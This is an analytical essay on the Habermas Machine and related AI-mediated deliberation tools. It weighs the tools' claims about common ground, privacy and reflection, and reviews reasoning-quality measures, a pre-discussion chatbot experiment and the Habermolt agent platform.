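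### What the designers mean by common ground

In their later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues define the machine's goal in terms of "common ground", which avoids some of these objections. They take the term from linguistics, where Robert Stalnaker used it for propositions that people accept for a conversation without necessarily believing them. Two neighbours who disagree about banning cars from the town centre might both accept, for one evening, that the council won't pay for a new car park. They can then argue about what to do within that limit, even if one privately thinks the council could find the money.

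If the machine looks for claims that participants accept for the sake of discussion, it doesn't have to treat anyone's convictions as an obstacle, and the complaint about overrating agreement is much weaker. But participants who accept a claim in this way haven't judged it to be true, so their acceptance isn't evidence of a better considered judgment.

The definition also fits the experiments badly. Participants rated how far they personally agreed with a statement, not whether they would accept it as a starting point. It also makes little sense to accept something for the purposes of a conversation if no conversation follows, and in the 2023 experiments the participants went on to the next question.

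Common ground can also include an agreed account of a disagreement, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that such a statement could set the agenda for a later discussion or vote, so that people don't waste time on points they already agree on. This is a good answer to the objection that the machine disregards disagreement, but they describe the statements in the *Science* paper as expressions of shared values, written in the first person plural. To get more statements that describe a dispute, the designers might have to change the selection step as well as the prompt, because a majority may well prefer a draft that expresses its own view.

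A statement describing the group's disagreement could improve reflection more than a consensus statement, if it gave each side's reasons as well as the numbers. For example, "Two of us oppose fines because they would fall hardest on the poor" gives the other three members an objection to answer. A count without reasons could represent the group's opinions equally well, so a test of the aggregation claim might not distinguish it from a statement that includes them.

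Tessler, Evans and colleagues also mention a weaker kind of agreement, which deliberative theorists call meta-consensus. People may accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with its content. Losing voters do this after most elections. Relying on this kind of agreement makes the demand for reflexivity more pressing, because people can't sensibly vouch for a process they have no chance to examine or contest. Participants don't see the predicted ballots or most of the drafts, so their acceptance would rest largely on trust in the designers.

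### Privacy and exchange

The designers defend the private setting by arguing that participants who never meet feel less pressure to give socially acceptable answers. Participants may be more willing to say what they really feel because the mediator won't judge them and nobody needs to know which view is theirs.

Habermas's own rules give this defence some support. People who keep quiet because they fear their boss or their neighbours aren't free to introduce any assertion they like, and a private text box may give them that freedom. It could also help them reflect, because it is easier to admit a doubt when no one is watching.

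Protecting participants from social pressure justifies anonymity, but anonymity doesn't require isolation. The machine could pass one participant's objection to another anonymously and ask for a reply. A shy participant would still be protected from her boss, and she would also learn what someone who disagrees thinks of her reasons. Even anonymous challenges could bring back some of the pressure, since people may dislike having a stranger criticize their opinion. The designers would need to show that this drawback outweighs what people learn from being challenged. At present they argue as if a procedure couldn't remove the pressure to please others without also removing the pressure to answer a good objection.

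### A tool inside a larger process

Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticize, refine, and approve or reject, and that the machine isn't meant to produce binding policies on its own. It might help the public set the agenda for a citizens' assembly, add new policy statements to a deliberative poll, or produce a first draft for parties negotiating over a text. They think some of the most practical uses may be in smaller bodies such as school boards and neighbourhood associations.

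This is their best reply to Palomo Hernández. If a school board receives a group statement on Monday and argues about it in public on Thursday, the public debate could meet nearly every requirement of Habermas's theory, because the outcome stays open to challenge, members can answer one another, and parents' organizations can join in.

It would also mean that the board, not the machine, does most of the reflecting. The machine would supply a fair summary of where people stand, which bears on the aggregation claim. To support the reflection claim, the designers would have to show that Thursday's meeting goes better with the statement than without it. The meeting might go better because members could skip the points they agree on and spend the evening on the hard ones. It might also go worse if a polished text makes the matter look settled and the two dissenters don't bother to argue. The 2023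 experiments don't show which is more likely, because they ended before any such meeting.

The reply also weakens the case for the machine. Tessler and colleagues present its speed, fairness and ability to handle large groups as its main opportunity. If an assembly still has to meet, hear experts and argue, its organizers save the time it takes to draft a statement but still pay for rooms and travel for weekend meetings. The savings are large only if the machine replaces the discussion, in which case the objections apply in full.

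## Additions meant to improve participants' reasoning

Participants in the 2023 sessions got no briefing, no help with their opinions and no answers to their arguments. Designers could add all three without changing how the machine drafts and selects statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest several additions, each at a different point in a session.

### Where new steps could attach

Participants would get a briefing before writing their opinions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for example, hears from experts, but the virtual citizens' assembly did not. A language model could also be an "expert on tap" that answers each participant's questions, using either documents the organizers have checked or a web search. The participant who thinks non-voters go to prison could ask it what the penalty is. Whoever chooses the documents can bias the answers, and in a web search the model chooses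 them. The model could mislead people even if everything it said was true, for instance by giving turnout figures for compulsory voting and leaving out how many people pay fines.

A coach would ask participants clarifying questions as they write. Tessler, Evans and colleagues hope these questions could reduce the advantage of people who express themselves well. If a participant writes only that people should be free not to vote, the coach could ask whether being allowed to hand in a blank ballot would meet that objection. The answer would also give the reward model more information, so a better group statement wouldn't prove that anyone had thought harder. And the question suggests an answer, which a participant may accept because it is easier than finding their own.

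Private preparation could start even earlier, with a chatbot that helps people learn about the topic and test their assumptions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that one-on-one coaching can build rapport, which increases the risk of manipulation. The same model would also talk to everyone, so a slight bias toward one side in every conversation could produce what looks like a genuine shift in public opinion.

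Once participants can see one another's claims, they could check them using notes modelled on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to posts. Participants would challenge doubtful claims, an AI system would help them find sources, and a vote like the machine's would decide which notes the group sees. A note could correct the participant who thinks no country lets people vote at 16, but only if the others could read her claim. Approval is also a poor test of truth, because if four of five members share a mistake, they may well reject the note that corrects it.

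The book *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an assistant that checks facts, summarizes feedback, detects contradictions and builds arguments. Detecting contradictions seems the most useful for reflection, because someone who wants both lower taxes and more prison places has to decide which matters more once the assistant points out the conflict. If the assistant builds people's arguments for them, they might not think the issue through themselves.

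The last addition would come after drafting. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes tracing each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it and letting participants challenge three clauses per round. In the session on compulsory voting, participants could have used the tracing to see that none of them had proposed the non-coercive measures. The proposal is untested, and it would mainly make statements more faithful to what people wrote.

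### Scoring what people say

To test whether an addition improves reasoning, researchers need a way to measure reasoning. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, turned Habermas's rules into a scoring system called the Discourse Quality Index. Coders read a debate and score every speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what people should or shouldn't do. They record whether the speaker could talk without interruption, how fully the speaker justified the demand, and whether the speaker appealed to the common good or to the interests of a group. They also score any attempt at compromise and the speaker's respect for the people affected, for other speakers' demands and for counterarguments.

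Justification has four levels. On compulsory voting, they might look like this:

- Level 0 has no reason: "We shouldn't fine people who don't vote."
- Level 1 has a reason without a clear link to the demand: "We shouldn't fine people. Think of the poor."
- Level 2 completes the link: "A fixed fine takes a larger share of a poor person's income, so it punishes them more."
- Level 3 has at least two complete justifications.

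Two coders who used the index to score a 1998 debate in the British House of Commons agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgments. The index leaves out sincerity because coders can't tell whether a speaker is sincere. It also doesn't assess the substance of the arguments, so a justification can count as complete even if it rests on a false belief.

Steenbergen and colleagues think researchers can use the index wherever deliberation is recorded. Habermas Machine sessions leave a record, although some critics deny that the participants are deliberating. Coders could score the justifications in both opinions and critiques. The score for interruptions would be useless, since nobody can interrupt. Respect for counterarguments is harder to score, because coders score it only if someone has raised a counterargument or the speaker anticipates one. People writing their first opinion haven't seen any counterarguments,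 so many opinions would get no score for it. Critiques fit the index better, because a participant has just read a group statement and can answer its reasons or propose a compromise, such as exempting people on low incomes from the fine.

### Scoring how reasons and preferences fit together

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) object that the Discourse Quality Index equates good deliberation with good procedure, even though people can justify their demands politely without weighing everything that matters. They propose the Deliberative Reason Index instead, which uses a private survey before and after a discussion. Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements of facts, values and beliefs about the issue, then rank a handful of policies.

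For every pair of participants, the researchers compare how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula that can be written as

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |r(reasons) − r(policies)|

Here r is the rank correlation between two people's rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The average is over all pairs of people in the group.

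If two people disagree about most of the reasons (−0.6) and most of the policies (−0.5), the two figures differ by 0.1 and the pair scores 0.8. If another pair agrees on most of the reasons (0.6) but hardly at all on the policies (0.1), the figures differ by 0.5 and the pair scores zero. The first pair scores higher, despite disagreeing more, because their different reasons account for their different choices. A group can therefore improve its score without moving toward consensus.

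The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. In an Australian citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest, it went from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, it improved in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys.

Since participants answer in private, this index would suit the Habermas Machine better than one designed for debates. The main obstacle is that every issue needs its own survey, which researchers usually build from long interviews and media coverage. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) reduced this work for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs by having a language model extract statements from news articles. The virtual citizens' assembly would have needed nine surveys, which seems manageable. Its participants would also have had to rank several policies on each question instead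 of rating one position statement.

A higher score would not necessarily show better reasoning. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that people could become more consistent by adopting an expert's framing of the issue. They consider this unlikely in forums where participants hear competing views, but in a Habermas Machine session one model writes everything the group reads. A group of five could also be perfectly consistent while sharing the same false belief about fines.

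### A chatbot before a group discussion

Li and colleagues' experiment tracking when opinions changed is also the best test so far of an added reflection step. It involved 1,173 people in the US, divided into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

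The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot, write a reflection or watch an unrelated video. Everyone first read a short factual primer and rated the policy, then spent seven minutes on their task. People who had done the same task then discussed the policy in a ten-minute text chat, with no AI involved.

The chatbot ran on Google's Gemma 4, with instructions to stay neutral and reply in two or three sentences. It helped participants state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It often did this by asking how the policy would work in practice. The written task addressed the same points with three fixed questions.

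The table gives the differences between conditions in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that chance could easily explain.

| Outcome | Chatbot vs. video | Chatbot vs. writing | Writing vs. video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality in the discussion | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05* |
| Empathy with opponents, before discussion | 0.07* | 0.15 | −0.07* |
| Understanding of opponents' reasons, before discussion | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.00* |
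| Empathy with opponents, after discussion | 0.14* | 0.15 | −0.02* |
| Understanding of opponents' reasons, after discussion | 0.13* | 0.13* | 0.00* |

The improvement in discourse quality is modest. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no effect. The gain over the video groups was larger (0.38 standard deviations) in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposite sides. The other 88 groups showed no clear benefit, but they were too few to rule out an effect as large as the overall one.

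Gemma 4 also scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. This is less worrying because its group scores correlated at 0.88 with those from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its scores for 108 messages correlated at 0.70 with human ratings. However, human ratings of respect for the groups affected by a policy had almost no correlation with Gemma's, partly because most messages got the same score.

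The results on empathy and understanding are weaker evidence because participants rated themselves. Compared with the video, the written task lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the policy by 0.20 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from people who had admitted a gap in their knowledge, which 42% did in the written task and 22% did with the chatbot. These people may just have judged their understanding more accurately. Similarly, someone who reports understanding opponents better after talking to a chatbot may not understand them better.

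One conversation shows how hard it is to ask a neutral question. A participant supported the Medicaid work requirement on the principle that people who get help should contribute to society, and later remarked that health creates wealth. The chatbot asked how that principle fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy to work. The participant found the issue "somewhat circular" and later told the group that the policy might be unfair to people with health problems. The chatbot's question was a good one, but it was also an argument against the policy. By the end of the experiment, opinions had moved in the same direction and by about the same amount in all three conditions, so there is no sign of strong steering on these topics. Li and colleagues accept that even a carefully designed chatbot could steer people without anyone intending it.

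### Would it help in a Habermas Machine session?

The main result of this experiment concerns what participants said to one another, and the benefit was clearest when someone in the group disagreed. In a Habermas Machine session, participants wouldn't hear the better arguments directly or answer them. A well-prepared participant might still write a better opinion or critique, but the experiment didn't test that.

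The ratings from before the discussion are more relevant because participants were still alone. At that stage, about 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% after the written task and 17% after the video. This suggests a chatbot could make people reconsider before they write an opinion, although their new rating isn't necessarily better.

The written task is also quite similar to a step in the Habermas Machine, where participants write alone for five minutes with less guidance than Li and colleagues gave. In their study, unaided writing didn't improve the later discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did (0.14 standard deviations). This makes it less likely that writing an opinion improves reflection much by itself.

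Researchers could compare the chatbot with the video by giving each to half of the participants in a Habermas Machine session. Coders who didn't know which participants had used the chatbot would score the opinions and critiques, and all participants would take the Deliberative Reason Index survey before and after. The coders would also need to compare the opinions with the chatbot transcripts, since a participant could get a high score by repeating a point the chatbot had raised.

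### Letting an AI agent deliberate instead

*Habermolt* describes a public website that instead removes most of the participants' work. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks for open discussions and takes part on its own in those where it judges its notes good enough. When a new candidate statement appears, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner, so a discussion has no fixed end. As of the May 2026 report, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 discussions.

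*Habermolt* compares 906 of these opinions, only 33 of which followed an interview about the topic. In the other cases, the user may not have thought about the question at all.

The designers also used ten discussions to test ten ways of producing a final statement. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users and how practical it was. The platform's own method ranked first for representation but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality, while a single prompt that asked for specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9. The designers conclude that agents don't recognize the more specific statement as their own, but the two judges' ratings differed sharply on this. GPT-5.4 mini rated the more specific statement as more representative than one from an ordinary prompt in 26% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%. Asking the users would have been a better test,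 including for the aggregation claim.

Users can still reflect when they answer interview questions, read the winning statement or review what their agent wrote, but few review anything. The designers acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences through an exchange of reasons, and that on their platform most of this is "offloaded to agents".

The AI agents that represent users in *Habermolt* may not deliberate very well. Flechtner's 2026 study analyzed 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. Their discourse quality was about as good as human groups', but their Deliberative Reason Index rose only slightly, mostly on the less ethically contested questions. The agents' views started out about a third as diverse as those in human assemblies and then spread further apart, whereas people's views usually move closer together.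 These agents didn't represent real users, so the results may not apply fully to *Habermolt*. They do show that a discussion can score well on discourse quality and barely improve on the Deliberative Reason Index, which is a good reason to use both measures.

Flechtner criticizes systems that assume language models can reliably integrate different people's perspectives, and includes the Habermas Machine among them. The criticism applies more to *Habermolt*, because the Habermas Machine's participants read the statements and vote on them. An agent could give its user a similar chance to respond by sending them the best opposing opinion and asking for a reply before it submits anything. That would make the interview more like the reflection step in Li and colleagues' experiment, but it would take up some of the time that delegation is meant to save.
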